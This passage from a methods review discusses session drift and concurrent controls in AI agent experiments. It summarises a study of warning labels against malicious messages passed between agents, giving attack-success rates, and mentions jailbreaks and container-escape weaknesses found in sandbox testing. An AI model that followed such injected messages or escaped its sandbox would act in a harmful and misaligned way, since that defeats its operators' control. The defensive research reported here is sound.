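Researchers often improve their agent's software between sessions, and even a change to its written instructions can change its accuracy substantially. When Hou and colleagues added notes on a benchmark's scoring conventions to the agent's library of instructions, accuracy on about 196 sequence questions was 91%, compared with 77% without the notes. A group that made such an update on Wednesday, while also adding a notebook, could wrongly credit the notebook with the gain. Hou and colleagues used three versions of the agent's code and recorded which batches ran on which version.

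Tools can change between sessions even if the researchers don't modify them. An agent that installs a software package during a run may get a newer release in the second session, and a live website may have new content or start blocking automated visitors. On two benchmarks, Hou and colleagues sent the agent's web traffic through a server that keeps a log. Such a log lets researchers check afterwards whether both arms saw the same pages. To ensure beforehand that they do, researchers would have to give the agents saved copies.

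A grading model can also drift, and the date is one possible cause. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date to another plausible one changed some of a grading model's verdicts. In safety tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a new date made 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) fail. Researchers who count jailbreaks could mistake this for the effect of a new defence.

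### Sessions that gave similar results

*Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of stability in a team of agents. The team, made up of a researcher, a coder and two kinds of reviewer, searches simulated particle-collider data for traces of an unknown particle. It ran 16 times a day on GPT-4.1 for five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but the average results stayed about the same.

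The number of failed runs varied more. Five of the 16 runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday. A run failed if, for example, the agents left out a requested result. In an earlier comparison, the same model with the same prompt had completed all 16 runs. Comparing Monday's five failures with none gives a p-value of about 0.04, but Monday was the worst of five days. Diefenbacher and colleagues regard the failures as normal fluctuation, which is reasonable, though 16 runs a day were too few to detect a moderate change.

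Nguyen's coding agent is a useful comparison because Nguyen hosted the model, which rules out unannounced changes by a provider. In the two sessions mentioned earlier, the unchanged agent solved 103 and 97 runs out of 512 each, a difference of 1.17 points. If sessions varied with a standard deviation of seven points, two sessions would be this close only about 9% of the time. This single pair is therefore mild evidence that session effects are smaller in this setup.

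In the GPT-4o study, the score also showed no trend over the three months, and weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. Most of Vasilyev's chatbots drifted slowly. On a scale from −5 to +5, two same-day answers from one chatbot about the same presidential action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, but Vasilyev had changed the order of the items every day, which probably explains most of the increase. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral.

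These results are less reassuring if the samples could have detected only large differences. The following figures account only for run noise and use the 5% threshold.

| Measurement | Comparison | Change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Diefenbacher and colleagues, failed runs | Two days, 16 runs each | From 10% to about 55% |
| Diefenbacher and colleagues, average result | Two days, 16 runs each | About one standard deviation of a single run |
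| Nguyen, solved runs | Two sessions, 512 runs each | At most about 7 points |
| *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* | Two weeks, 560 answers each | About 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Cummins-Mburu and colleagues | Two days, about 100 tests each | At most about 18 points |

The figures for Nguyen and *GardenBench* are upper limits because both sessions used the same tasks, which removes some of the noise. Session effects of two or three points are compatible with every row. A seven-point effect looks high for single calls to a fixed model version, but the five-day test of the agent team can't exclude it. In a team, a change of less than half a point per step can also grow to seven points, as the earlier 30-step example showed.

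### Detecting a change

The easiest precaution is to save the identifiers returned with each response. Some model names contain a date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, one of the two versions that Panossian used. Some providers also return a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced the answer. Hou and colleagues recorded the model name, build number and fingerprint for their agent's model. If the fingerprint differs between Monday and Thursday, the group knows that the provider changed something.

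A matching fingerprint is much weaker evidence, because a change may not alter it. It also can't rule out changes on the researcher's side, such as a new date in the prompt or an updated package. In the Opus 5 episode, the model's name and stated knowledge cutoff stayed the same, and Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed since July. Vasilyev could see the change only in the model's judgments.

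On six days, Sonnet 5 stated a different cutoff and wrote longer comments, but its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed. A researcher could therefore have pooled the days with little harm when analyzing those scores, but not when analyzing comment length.

Token probabilities are a more sensitive signal where the provider reports them, often as logarithms (log-probabilities). Suppose a model's probability of starting its answer to a fixed question with "Yes" rises from 60% to 62%. Researchers who only counted answers would need about 9,300 in each session for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With the probabilities, they can see it in a few calls. They should first repeat the question within one session, because rounding on the server also changes the probabilities slightly.

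A test this sensitive will also detect changes that do not affect the outcome. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that shift a model's token probabilities as far as possible. For Mistral-Small-24B, they found dates that shifted the probabilities more than any of 16 random dates on all four benchmarks, but accuracy did not fall significantly on any benchmark.

Researchers can also send a fixed set of probe prompts in every session and compare the answers. The lengths of the answers and their confidence ratings often reveal a change sooner than right-or-wrong scores do. Mistral's comments, for example, were longer on every day after the switch than on any day before it. This method works best when researchers have recorded how much the answers normally vary within and between days, because otherwise ordinary variation will look like an update.

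The group still needs an A/A comparison between days to see whether a change affects the power-grid team itself, and this test requires the most runs. With 50 runs in each of two sessions and a success rate near 50%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 28 percentage points.

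## Agent experiments in which the control was run at another time

Some published agent experiments compare arms run in different sessions and describe the timing in enough detail to judge how much it could have affected the results. In one, the author later reran two of the arms on the same day, and the effect shrank.

### Warning labels on messages between agents

In *The Envelope Layer*, Yuelin Han tested whether an agent resists an attack better if a label warns it not to trust a message from another agent. The same malicious request arrived with no label, a weak label or a strong one. Han used two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, and ran each with five language models. In nearly every run, the model refused, the agent program blocked the attack after the model had complied, or the attack succeeded.

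Han had results for the condition without a label from an earlier study, but measured it again with 100 runs per program. On OpenClaw, refusals fell from 39% to 16%, and successful attacks rose from 35% to 73%. On Claude Code, refusals fell from 34% to 26%, and successful attacks rose from 57% to 68%, though that rise could be chance (p = 0.14). No message in either set of runs had a label, so something else must have caused the change on OpenClaw.

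That change in the control is large enough to reverse a conclusion. With the weak label, 49% of attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. The label seems to have made the agent easier to attack by 14 points if compared with the old control of 35%, but harder to attack by 24 points if compared with the new control of 73%. Han used the new control, but did not complete its runs on the same day as the labelled runs either.

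Time is only one possible cause of the jump from 35% to 73%. For one of the five models on OpenClaw, Han had cut the token limit from 131,072 to 16,384. That model accounts for 20 of the 100 new runs, so the limit can explain at most 20 of the 38 points. Han also suspects that the make-up of the earlier control group contributed to the jump. The token limit was the same in all arms of the main comparison, so it cannot explain the 24-point fall.

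To separate the effect of the label from that of the timing, Han then made 120 runs within one day, half with no label and half with the weak label. Each pairing of program and model had six runs of each kind, in random order with no more than two of the same kind in a row. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent program | Label | Earlier study | Main comparison | One-day test |
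|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | 35% | 73% | 83% |
| OpenClaw | Weak | – | 49% | 77% |
| OpenClaw | Strong | – | 18% | – |
| Claude Code | None | 57% | 68% | 63% |
| Claude Code | Weak | – | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Code | Strong | – | 2% | – |

In the one-day test, the weak label lowered successful attacks by 7 points on OpenClaw (p = 0.75) and by 13 on Claude Code (p = 0.43), versus 24 and 36 points in the main comparison. Han calculates that 30 runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of about 34 points, so a true effect of 24 points would have had at best an even chance of being detected.

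The 95% intervals are correspondingly wide, running from a 14-point rise to a 27-point fall on OpenClaw and from an 11-point rise to a 36-point fall on Claude Code. Both include zero, and both include the estimate from the main comparison, although on Claude Code only just. The smaller falls are therefore compatible with a timing artefact but do not prove one. In addition, 24 of the 120 runs could not have shown a benefit, because with two of the models on OpenClaw every attack succeeded with and without the label.

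The labelled runs provide better evidence that the sessions differed. The main comparison and the one-day test used the same weak label, programs and models, yet the attack success rate rose from 49% to 77% on OpenClaw and from 32% to 50% on Claude Code. If all runs were independent, a shift this large across the two programs combined would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known.

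Much of the shift on OpenClaw happened after the model had made its decision. In the main comparison, the model went along with the attack in 69% of the labelled runs, but only 49% of attacks succeeded. In the one-day test, every attack that the model did not refuse succeeded. Han warns that the share of blocked attacks varies over time. Counting only refusals, the weak label's effect on OpenClaw was fairly close in the two tests, at 15 points in the main comparison and 10 in the one-day test. On Claude Code, the corresponding effects were 32 and 17 points.

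Han concludes that the size of the label's benefit is specific to a batch of runs, but that its direction is not due to drift. The first conclusion is sound, but the data don't establish the second, because even if the label had no effect, successful attacks would fall on both programs about a quarter of the time. With one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, more attacks succeeded with the label than without it on both programs.

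The evidence for the strong label is better, even though the one-day test left it out. The label coincided with falls of 55 points on OpenClaw and 66 on Claude Code. The largest change between sessions in the same condition was 38 points, and the token limit may explain part of that. A session effect of that size would still leave the strong label with a benefit, but these runs can't establish how large, because Han ran the conditions one group after another and so tested each label at a different time.

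### A revised team in a new session

Nguyen ran into the same ambiguity with a two-agent team that repairs software, in which a root agent hands the task to a coder agent. In the first version of the team, the root would submit an empty patch (a set of changes to the code) if the coder stopped after a malformed tool call. In a later version, the root could only pass on the request and restart the coder. The first version solved 20 of 30 tasks, and the later version, run in a different session, solved 16 of the same 30.

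The two versions differed on six tasks, of which the first version solved five and the later version solved one, giving a p-value of 0.22. With six such tasks, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the same version solves all of them. Nguyen writes that the data cannot show whether the changed root or the session accounts for the gap.

Run-to-run variation could account for the whole gap, in which case neither explanation is needed. Nguyen also reran two other agents, with identical files but on different hardware, on tasks they had already attempted, and six of the 34 outcomes changed. The two versions of the team differed on six of 30, nearly the same proportion.

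The records show that load differed between sessions, but the time limit stopped four runs of the later version and three of the earlier one, so time-outs explain little of the four-task gap. Other session effects remain possible, and their size cannot be estimated directly because no agent was run in both sessions.

The order reversed on 40 further tasks, of which the later version solved 22 and an intermediate version of the team, run in yet another session, solved 19. Over all 70 tasks, the later version solved 38 and the two earlier ones combined solved 39. A reader who saw only the first 30 tasks might have blamed the new root for a loss that did not continue.

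Two other variants show how a session effect can be confounded with the treatment. Both had a shorter time limit than the first version, and one also had a rewritten prompt for the coder. They ran in their own sessions and solved 17 and 15 of the original 30 tasks. The time limit stopped 11 runs of the variant with the new prompt. A shorter limit and a busier machine should both increase time-outs, so Nguyen concludes only that neither variant solved more tasks.

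The same caution applies when there seems to be no effect. Nguyen tested whether agents do worse when they can't run a project's own tests by comparing sessions with and without that restriction. One agent solved 19 tasks with the restriction and 17 without it, and another solved 17 both times. The restriction may well be harmless, but a favourable session could have hidden a small loss.

In later experiments with a smaller model, Nguyen put the unchanged agent into the same job queue as each modified one. On a set of 48 tasks, the unchanged agent succeeded in 19, 21 and 20 of 96 runs in three separate sessions, so session effects on that machine were evidently small. The team of two agents had run on a rented computer with a different model, so these figures are little evidence about session effects there.

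### Control runs from an earlier batch

Chen's study of customer-service agents had far more runs, which makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on timing. Chen looked for collapses, in which an agent gives at least five replies in a row of no more than two tokens each, without calling a tool. In one batch of three arms, Chen translated only the agent's policy, only its tool descriptions or only its error messages into Chinese. For comparison, Chen reused two earlier arms, one entirely in English and one with all three documents in Chinese.

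| Documents in Chinese | When run | Conversations that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier | 106 of 1,080 (9.8%) |
| All three | Earlier | 19 of 1,080 (1.8%) |
| Tool descriptions | New batch | 7 of 1,080 (0.6%) |
| Policy | New batch | 28 of 1,080 (2.6%) |
| Error messages | New batch | 49 of 1,080 (4.5%) |

The new batch ran at least a day after the earlier runs, and the provider offered no fixed model version. Chen compared earlier conversations with new ones that had the same task, simulated customer, customer language and repetition number. This matching removes differences between easy and hard tasks, but not the effect of anything that influenced a whole period, because each pair has one old conversation and one new one.

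Chen still concludes that translating each document was associated with fewer collapses, but no longer treats this as a causal estimate from a single session. Chen also still notes that the three effects are not additive. Translating the tool descriptions lowered the collapse rate by 9.2 points, translating the policy by 7.2 and translating the error messages by 5.3, but translating all three together lowered it by only 8.1.

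The main conclusion that Chen weakens is the ranking of the three documents, especially the finding that translating only the tool descriptions worked better than translating everything. That difference is 1.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.9), which taken alone would suggest a real difference. But even without the timing problem, the study had only a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and when such a small study does find an effect, it usually overestimates it. Chen says that running the arms again in one period, in reverse order, would settle the question, but Chen did not run them.

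Comparing the three new arms with each other gives stronger evidence that translation has an effect than comparing them with the old baseline. They collapsed 7, 28 and 49 times, but should have collapsed about equally often if translation did nothing and only the period mattered. Judging by the intervals that Chen reports for other comparisons, the gap between tool descriptions and error messages is too large to be due to chance. The batch spanned a rebuild of the computing environment, with a pause of less than an hour, but a check over much longer intervals found no sign of a change in the model.

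Timing therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but it could explain part of it. The effect of translating the error messages is the most doubtful. If the all-English agent's collapse rate had drifted from 9.8% to about 4.5% by the time of the new batch, translating the error messages would have had no effect, though translating the tool descriptions would still have prevented most collapses. The data cannot rule out this drift because nobody ran the all-English agent in the new batch.

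Hou and colleagues produced a similar mixture while trying to make a comparison fairer. Two of the controllers that steered their biomedical agent had shorter time limits than a controller based on a general language model. The researchers gave all of them 30 seconds per request and reran those two arms on a later version of the code. They kept the other arms from the first version, so the main results combine both versions.

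The load also differed, because the two rerun arms always ran three tasks in parallel, while the other arms ran six in some batches. Hou and colleagues measured a slowdown with an inactive controller, which shows that such differences can affect run times considerably. Correcting the time limits was reasonable, but it left two differences between the arms that a full rerun would have avoided.

### Overlapping runs and random order

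A stricter schedule does not always change the result. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Haoyu Zhang, Yi Feng and colleagues tested whether image-reading models refuse harmless but sensitive-sounding requests more often when a blank image comes with them. The experiment used single models, not teams of agents. The two arms started together and largely overlapped, as described earlier, but each ran as a separate batch, so a brief disturbance could have affected more requests in one arm than in the other.

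Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with both arms in one batch. They took 100 prompts, each once with the blank image and once without, shuffled the 200 requests and sent them off together. The increase in refusals due to the image was as follows:

| Model | Separate, overlapping batches | One shuffled batch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 points | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 points | 23 points |
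| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 points | 42 points |

The result held for Qwen and Claude. A change of four points is well within chance for 100 prompts, and the two changes went in opposite directions. Gemini returned the same 200 responses as before, so its perfect agreement isn't evidence either way. Zhang and colleagues point this out and rely on the other two models.

This makes it very unlikely that scheduling produced the increase in refusals. It is a weaker test of non-concurrent controls in general, because the original arms had already shared most of their session. The effect was also large compared with the usual variation between jobs. Qwen's refusal rate without an image was 51%, 54% and 53% in three separate jobs, so even a control from another job would have led to the same conclusion. A team of agents may be less stable, as explained earlier, and many treatments change results by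 only a few points.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes agents that play a game in which some players hide which side they are on. Heavy load could cause more model calls to fail, and if the fallback moves hurt one side more than the other, the win rate would change. The experimenters therefore repeated one arm with a concurrency setting of 32 instead of 4.

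No model calls failed at either setting, so failed calls do not explain the main result. The good side's win rate stayed within the range of the other arms, but that range is broad enough that a sizeable change could fit within it. The experimenters also repeated only one arm, so the check does not show whether the differences between arms would persist in a new session.

### Separations that disappeared

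A brief search of preprints found no multi-agent experiment in which a difference between arms run in separate sessions disappeared when both were rerun together, though the search was too limited to show that none exists. The one-day test in *The Envelope Layer* comes closest. The difference shrank but did not disappear, and the test was too small to distinguish a reduced effect from none.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) contains a different kind of false difference. In its system, one agent ranks the rare diseases a patient might have, and later agents check the ranking, suggest follow-up questions and write an explanation. The experimenters removed one later agent at a time and reran the whole system on 624 patients. Removing a later agent cannot change a ranking that is already complete, but the share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points.

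Each rerun called the ranking agent again at a temperature of 0.3, and the agent gave somewhat different scores. The largest resulting change would have suggested that the agent writing the explanation makes the ranking worse (p = 0.063), but with six comparisons, a p-value that low turns up by chance about a third of the time. *CausalOdyssey* therefore provides a convincing false separation in a multi-agent system, but it does not show that the date of the runs contributed to it.

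Differences can also disappear when every control is concurrent. Nguyen chose three modified agents because each had beaten the unchanged agent in a first test, by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. On new tasks, again with the unchanged agent in the same queue, the first two gains disappeared. The third shrank to 4.1 points and narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025 (p = 0.04). These agents were the best of several variants, so luck probably contributed to their first results.

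Attributing a vanished separation to timing would therefore also require A/A comparisons between the sessions, which few researchers have a reason to run. A group whose improvement disappears on a second attempt is more likely to drop the idea than to publish a paper on why it first seemed to work, so the published cases probably understate how often timing produces a spurious separation.

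## Interleaved batches

The power-grid group could have avoided its problem by running both arms on both days. In an interleaved batch, runs with and without the notebook share a session, so a new model version or a busy server affects both arms. How well this works depends on the order of the runs and on whether one run can influence another.

### The procedure

For 50 runs per arm, the group would take these steps:

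1. List all 100 runs before starting any of them, with the task, the arm and the random seed of each. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a task, such as which component is faulty.
2. Divide the list into small batches that contain each arm equally often, such as 25 batches of two runs with the notebook and two without. Where possible, the arms in a batch get the same tasks and seeds.
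3. Put the runs of each batch in random or counterbalanced order, and save that order. Counterbalancing means that each arm takes each position equally often.
4. Send all runs through one queue, with the same machine, account, software and limits.
5. Record when each run starts and ends, which model version answered, and every error.
6. Rerun failed runs by a rule, written in advance, that ignores the arm.

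A saved run order keeps the experimenters from choosing the next run based on the results so far. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long security tasks, stores this order with the model settings and the limits for each run. It also saves digests, short codes that reveal whether anyone has changed an important file. The launch program can only start the next eligible run in the stored order.

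Researchers can use start times to check for drift afterwards. Panossian compared the earlier and later halves of 320 samples. The largest gap in one group of measures was 7.8%, only about half its standard error because that measure varied so much between samples. The check found no sign of drift, but it would probably have missed any change in that measure smaller than about 40%. The better reason not to worry about drift is that Panossian collected the samples in a short time, with eight requests running at once.

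The rerun rule has to separate equipment failures from agent failures. If a server crashes, the group can repeat the run. If the team works normally but doesn't find the fault, the run counts as a failure. The same should usually apply if the team runs out of time. If teams with the notebook run out of time in 20% of runs and find the fault in half of the others, their success rate is 40%. Repeating every timed-out run until it finished would make the rate appear to be 50%. Repeats should also follow quickly, because a rerun three days later is no longer concurrent with the rest of its batch.

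### Alternation, random order and overlap

Researchers describe several different schedules as running the arms together. In the table, C is a control run and T a treatment run.

| Schedule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | CCCC, later TTTT | Any change between sessions looks like an effect |
| Overlapping jobs | CCCC alongside TTTT | A short disturbance can affect one arm more |
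| Strict alternation | CTCTCTCT | A regular disturbance can coincide with one arm |
| Complete shuffle | CCTCTTCT | One arm can have more early runs by chance |
| Shuffled batches of four | CTTC, TCTC | A change within a batch leaves a small error |

Strict alternation handles slow drift well but is vulnerable to anything that happens at regular intervals. Suppose a provider allows a fixed number of requests per hour and each run takes half an hour. If every control run starts on the hour, every treatment run can use only the requests that remain. Reversing the order in every other batch would prevent this.

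Computer scientists found similar problems when measuring how fast programs run on rented servers. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) reports that Abedi and Brecht showed that trial order can change an experiment's conclusions, and that they proposed randomizing it. In *Boosting Metrics for Cloud Services Evaluation* (2017), researchers shuffled the full list of 210 trials for each of two types of Amazon server.

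A complete shuffle balances the arms only on average. If success rates shift by 20 points halfway through the power-grid group's 100 runs, one arm will usually have a few more runs after the shift than the other, which typically moves the difference between arms by about two points. With 25 shuffled batches of four, a single shift can unbalance at most one batch, which moves the overall difference by at most 0.8 points.

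The one-day test in *The Envelope Layer* also randomized the order within batches. *The Uncontrolled Variable* mostly relied on overlap in time between the arms. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected both arms of every comparison in one job because their models' answers varied even at temperature zero and no provider let them set a seed. Using one job rules out a change between days but not a short disturbance.

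### Why a shared session effect cancels

In the notation used earlier, the difference between the arms in batch $b$ is

$$D_b = (\mu + \tau + S_b + \bar\varepsilon_{T,b}) - (\mu + S_b + \bar\varepsilon_{C,b}) = \tau + (\bar\varepsilon_{T,b} - \bar\varepsilon_{C,b})$$

The session effect $S_b$ cancels regardless of its size, so the group doesn't have to know what caused it or even notice it. The treatment effect $\tau$ and run noise remain, and the noise averages out over many batches.

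Suppose the notebook has no effect, and any team succeeds in 30% of runs in session 1 and 50% in session 2. With 100 runs per arm, the expected results under different schedules are as follows.

| Schedule and comparison | Control | Treatment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in session 1, treatment in session 2 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Control split 80/20, treatment split 20/80, sessions pooled | 34% | 46% | 12 points |
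| The same split, within session 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| The same split, within session 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The 12-point gap appears even though both arms ran in both sessions. The control succeeded in 24 of its 80 runs in session 1 and 10 of its 20 runs in session 2, while the treatment had 6 successes in session 1 and 40 in session 2. The pooled control rate therefore comes mostly from the worse session, and the pooled treatment rate mostly from the better one.

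Comparing within sessions removes this bias even with the uneven split, but the estimate is less precise than it would be with an even split. The difference averaged over the two sessions has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, compared with 6.8 if each arm had 50 runs per session. The group would need about 56% more runs at the uneven split to match that precision.

### Analysing the batches

The analysis is structured like the schedule. The group calculates the difference between the arms within each batch, counting each team as one result, and averages these differences.

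A permutation test gives a p-value for the average difference. If the notebook had no effect, every run would have ended the same way under the other label. The group therefore shuffles the labels within each batch, recalculates the average difference and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the schedule limited the number of consecutive runs of one kind, the shuffles must be restricted in the same way.

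Shuffling labels across sessions would give the wrong answer for the 80/20 split. Each shuffled arm would get about half its runs from each session, so the shuffled gaps would centre on zero and the real gap of 12 points would look unusual. Shuffling only within sessions preserves the split, so the pooled gaps centre on 12 points and the real gap looks ordinary.

Very small batches limit how low the p-value can go. A batch with one run per arm has only two possible arrangements, so five such batches have 32 combined, and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06. With twelve runs, the minimum is 0.03 if they are split into six pairs and 0.009 if they are split into three batches of four, because each batch of four has six arrangements. But larger batches take longer, which makes a change of session within a batch more likely.

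### 4,620 coding jobs

Nguyen used interleaved batches to test whether small errors in a local copy of a competition's test system affect a coding agent. One arm sent the agent's model the same prompts as the official system. Each of the other four contained one known discrepancy, such as leaving out the model's earlier reasoning. For each of four repeats of 231 tasks, the five arms ran back to back in counterbalanced order, giving 924 batches and 4,620 jobs.

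The jobs took about 21 hours. About an hour after the start, another program began using part of the graphics processor's memory. The experiment also stopped three times: once when the job runner reached its limit on open files, once when an outside signal ended it, and once when the model server ran out of memory. If Nguyen had run the arms one after another, only the first would have had any time without the competing program.

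After each stop, Nguyen continued with jobs that had never started, and reran the 24 interrupted jobs once, at the end. The rule was the same for every arm, but eight of the interrupted jobs came from the arm without earlier reasoning, compared with three to five from each of the others. Jobs in that arm were slower and made up about 31% of the total running time, so one would expect them to account for about that share of the interruptions.

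Repeating interrupted jobs can slightly favour a slow arm. Long jobs are more likely to be in progress when the system stops, and this agent's long jobs failed more often than its short ones, so the repeat gives the arm a second attempt at a job that was probably going to fail. The effect was negligible here, since counting the slow arm's eight interrupted jobs as failures changed its estimated loss only from 2.06 to 2.16 points.

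For the main test, Nguyen counted each arm's successful repeats on each task, from zero to four, and subtracted the reference arm's count from the other arm's. If a discrepancy has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore compares the actual total of these differences with the totals from every combination of signs. It flips the sign for a whole task at a time because repeats of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

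No arm differed detectably from the reference. The arm without earlier reasoning did worse on 34 tasks and better on 20, which gives p = 0.11 before correcting for the four comparisons. The corrected intervals include a loss of up to 5.1 points in that arm and a gain of up to 3.5 points in another. The interleaved schedule makes drift an unlikely explanation for any of these results, but it does not make small effects detectable.

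### Random call order in a writing experiment

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, asked whether a model writing a research proposal claims less undeserved novelty if it sees an earlier paper that already contains the central idea. In their third study, each batch consisted of three calls to the same model about the same research idea. One call included the earlier paper, one a related paper without the idea, and one neutral filler text. The program made the three calls in random order, so the call with the earlier paper did not always come last. Thirty ideas, three models and two repeats gave 180 batches, all complete.

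Within each batch, the analysis compared the two calls that included real papers. It then averaged the six differences for each idea and treated the 30 averages as the observations. Showing the model the earlier paper had no clear effect on the novelty score. The estimated reduction was −0.13 (95% interval −0.74 to 0.47), so the score was slightly worse with the paper.

Du and colleagues also required each retry of a failed call to keep the same idea, model, repeat and arm, so a successful answer from another model could not fill the gap. They did not score a time-out as zero, because zero is the best possible result on a scale that counts undeserved claims. With a success rate, a time-out scored as zero would instead count as the worst result.

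These were single calls, which take far less time than a multi-agent run. Random order within a batch helps only if the batch fits into one session.

### Arms that react differently to the same session

The cancellation fails if a session affects one arm more than the other. Suppose the notebook raises the success rate by 20 points when the servers are quiet and does nothing when they are busy. An interleaved experiment on one quiet and one busy day gives an average effect of 10 points. That average is correct for the two days together, but it isn't the effect on either day and doesn't predict the effect next month.

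The group can fix this by spreading the batches over several days and times of day and reporting the difference for each session. If the differences vary more between sessions than run-to-run noise would explain, the group should count each session as one observation when it makes claims about future sessions.

A time limit can make a shared slowdown affect one arm more than the other. In Nguyen's experiment, the agent generated nearly twice as many tokens without its earlier reasoning and took 137 seconds on average instead of 78. It failed at the five-minute limit in 11.5% of runs, compared with 1.8% in the reference arm. The busy machine slowed both arms but probably pushed more of the slower arm's runs over the limit.

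If Nguyen leaves out the failures at the time limit, the estimated loss shrinks from 2.1 to 1.3 points, but this also removes failures that the discrepancy caused by slowing the agent. If speed isn't part of the question, a limit on tokens or steps works better than one on minutes because it doesn't depend on how busy the machine is.

### Arms that slow each other down

Running the arms together can make them compete for the same resources. The notebook adds model calls, and if both arms share a rate limit, those calls can delay the control runs too. The comparison then underestimates the delay the notebook causes.

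Nguyen measured this competition in speed tests on a local server. The small model generated 106 tokens per second with one request at a time, and 76 per request with eight at once. An arm that sends many parallel requests therefore slows every other run in progress.

The simplest remedy is to stay well below the limit, if necessary by doing one run at a time. Separate accounts also work, but the group should regularly swap them between arms in case the provider treats the accounts differently. When runs compete for tools, *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes replacing the tools with mock ones that always take the same time to respond, then repeating the test with the real ones.

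An A/A comparison can show whether a problem remains. The group runs some control teams alongside other control teams and some alongside teams with the notebook, in random order. If control teams succeed less often alongside notebook teams, the arms are interfering with each other.

### Runs that leave something behind

A run can also influence the next one. If a team with the notebook writes down which component is faulty and the file remains on the server, a control team may find it an hour later. Databases, installed packages and changed website accounts can also carry information or damage from run to run. Interleaving makes this a bigger problem for the comparison because treatment runs now come directly before control runs.

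The most reliable remedy is to give each run a fresh copy of everything it can change. Nguyen started every job in a new container, an isolated environment with its own files, and cut off its network access. Du and colleagues let the experimental arms share stored copies of identical source texts, but never let them share proposals or feedback on those proposals.

Jobs are hard to isolate. Earlier versions of Nguyen's container system passed all their own escape tests, yet independent checks found nine serious ways for a job to affect or read things outside its container. In one version, a job could reserve 10 gigabytes of the host's disk in 0.005 seconds, which could make other jobs fail. These were deliberate attacks, but an agent could also fill a disk by accident.

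Some effects, such as a used-up request allowance, disappear by themselves. A pause between runs, called a wash-out period, is enough to deal with these if it lasts longer than the effect. It doesn't help with saved files or with people who remember what happened.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which users persist from one request to the next. A user starts with a routine request and moves on to a difficult one if the answer is excellent. The old and new models both give usable answers to 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, the figure is 30% for the old model and 70% for the new one. The new model gives many more excellent first answers, so more of its second requests are difficult. As a result, only 72% of its second answers are usable, compared with 83% for the old model.

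If each user switched models after the first request, the old model would receive the difficult requests that resulted from using the new one. With Li's probabilities, 37% of the old model's second answers would be usable, compared with 88% of the new model's. Each persistent user or simulated society should therefore stay in one arm and count as one run.

Discarding the early part of every run as burn-in doesn't solve this problem either. Li points out that this gives more weight to later requests, where the two models may face increasingly different tasks. In the example, the old model leads by 5.6 points over both requests and by 11.1 points if the experimenter drops the first.

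### Runs that outlast a session

If a simulated society runs for days, even a batch of two consecutive runs can span several sessions. The group can instead start one run of each arm at the same time and compare them as a pair, so that an update partway through affects both.

Software engineers use the same idea to compare the speed of two programs on shared machines. *Duet Benchmarking* reports that running the programs simultaneously and comparing them directly made measurements 2.3 to 12.5 times as accurate for one set of test programs. Agent experiments would usually gain much less, because simultaneous runs share the server's condition but not the random choices that make identical teams get different results.

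When two long runs start together but one arm works faster, a model update may reach the faster arm near the end of the task and the slower arm in the middle. A group can time-stamp every step to see when this could have happened, and run A/A pairs to measure how far two identically configured teams diverge when they start together. If neither is enough, the group can shorten the task or run a fixed copy of the model on its own server.

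### The cost of new control runs

Interleaving requires new control runs, which the group may think it already has. Suppose it has 50 control runs stored from Monday and can do 100 more runs. It could use all 100 for the notebook, or split them evenly between the notebook and a new control.

At success rates near 50%, run noise alone gives the difference between arms a standard deviation of 8.7 points with the stored control and 10 points with the new one. The stored control is more precise only if session effects have a standard deviation below about 3.5 points. If theirs is seven points, the standard deviation of the difference with the stored control rises to 13.2 points. The new control also lets the group calculate the uncertainty of its result without knowing how much sessions vary.

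A group needs fewer new control runs if several variants are ready at the same time. Ten notebooks can share one set of 50 control runs in the same batches, for a total of 550 runs, the same as with a stored control arm. Variants developed one after another each need new control runs, so interleaving them takes more runs than using a stored control arm. Any batches added later should also contain both arms.

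A shared control needs enough runs, because random error in its score affects every comparison. When Nguyen tested five variants of an agent together, all five beat the unchanged agent. The unchanged agent had its lowest score of three sessions that day, so chance probably lowered its score slightly and made all five variants look better. With ten variants and a fixed total number of runs, the comparisons are most precise if the control gets about three times as many runs as each variant.

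On a stable machine, the benefit of running a new control can be small. The last of Nguyen's three modified agents scored 4.1 points above the concurrent control and 2.9 points above the unchanged agent's runs from an earlier session. Even this small difference mattered, because Nguyen's rule for accepting a modification required a gain of at least 3.45 points. The agent met that condition only against the concurrent control, and it still failed the rule because of its p-value.

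## Top-up sampling

Top-up sampling means adding runs to an experiment after a first set is complete. The risks depend on why researchers add the runs.

| Reason for adding runs | What it guards against | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some runs failed for technical reasons | Arms that are too small or unequal | The treatment causes some of the failures, or the replacements come from another session |
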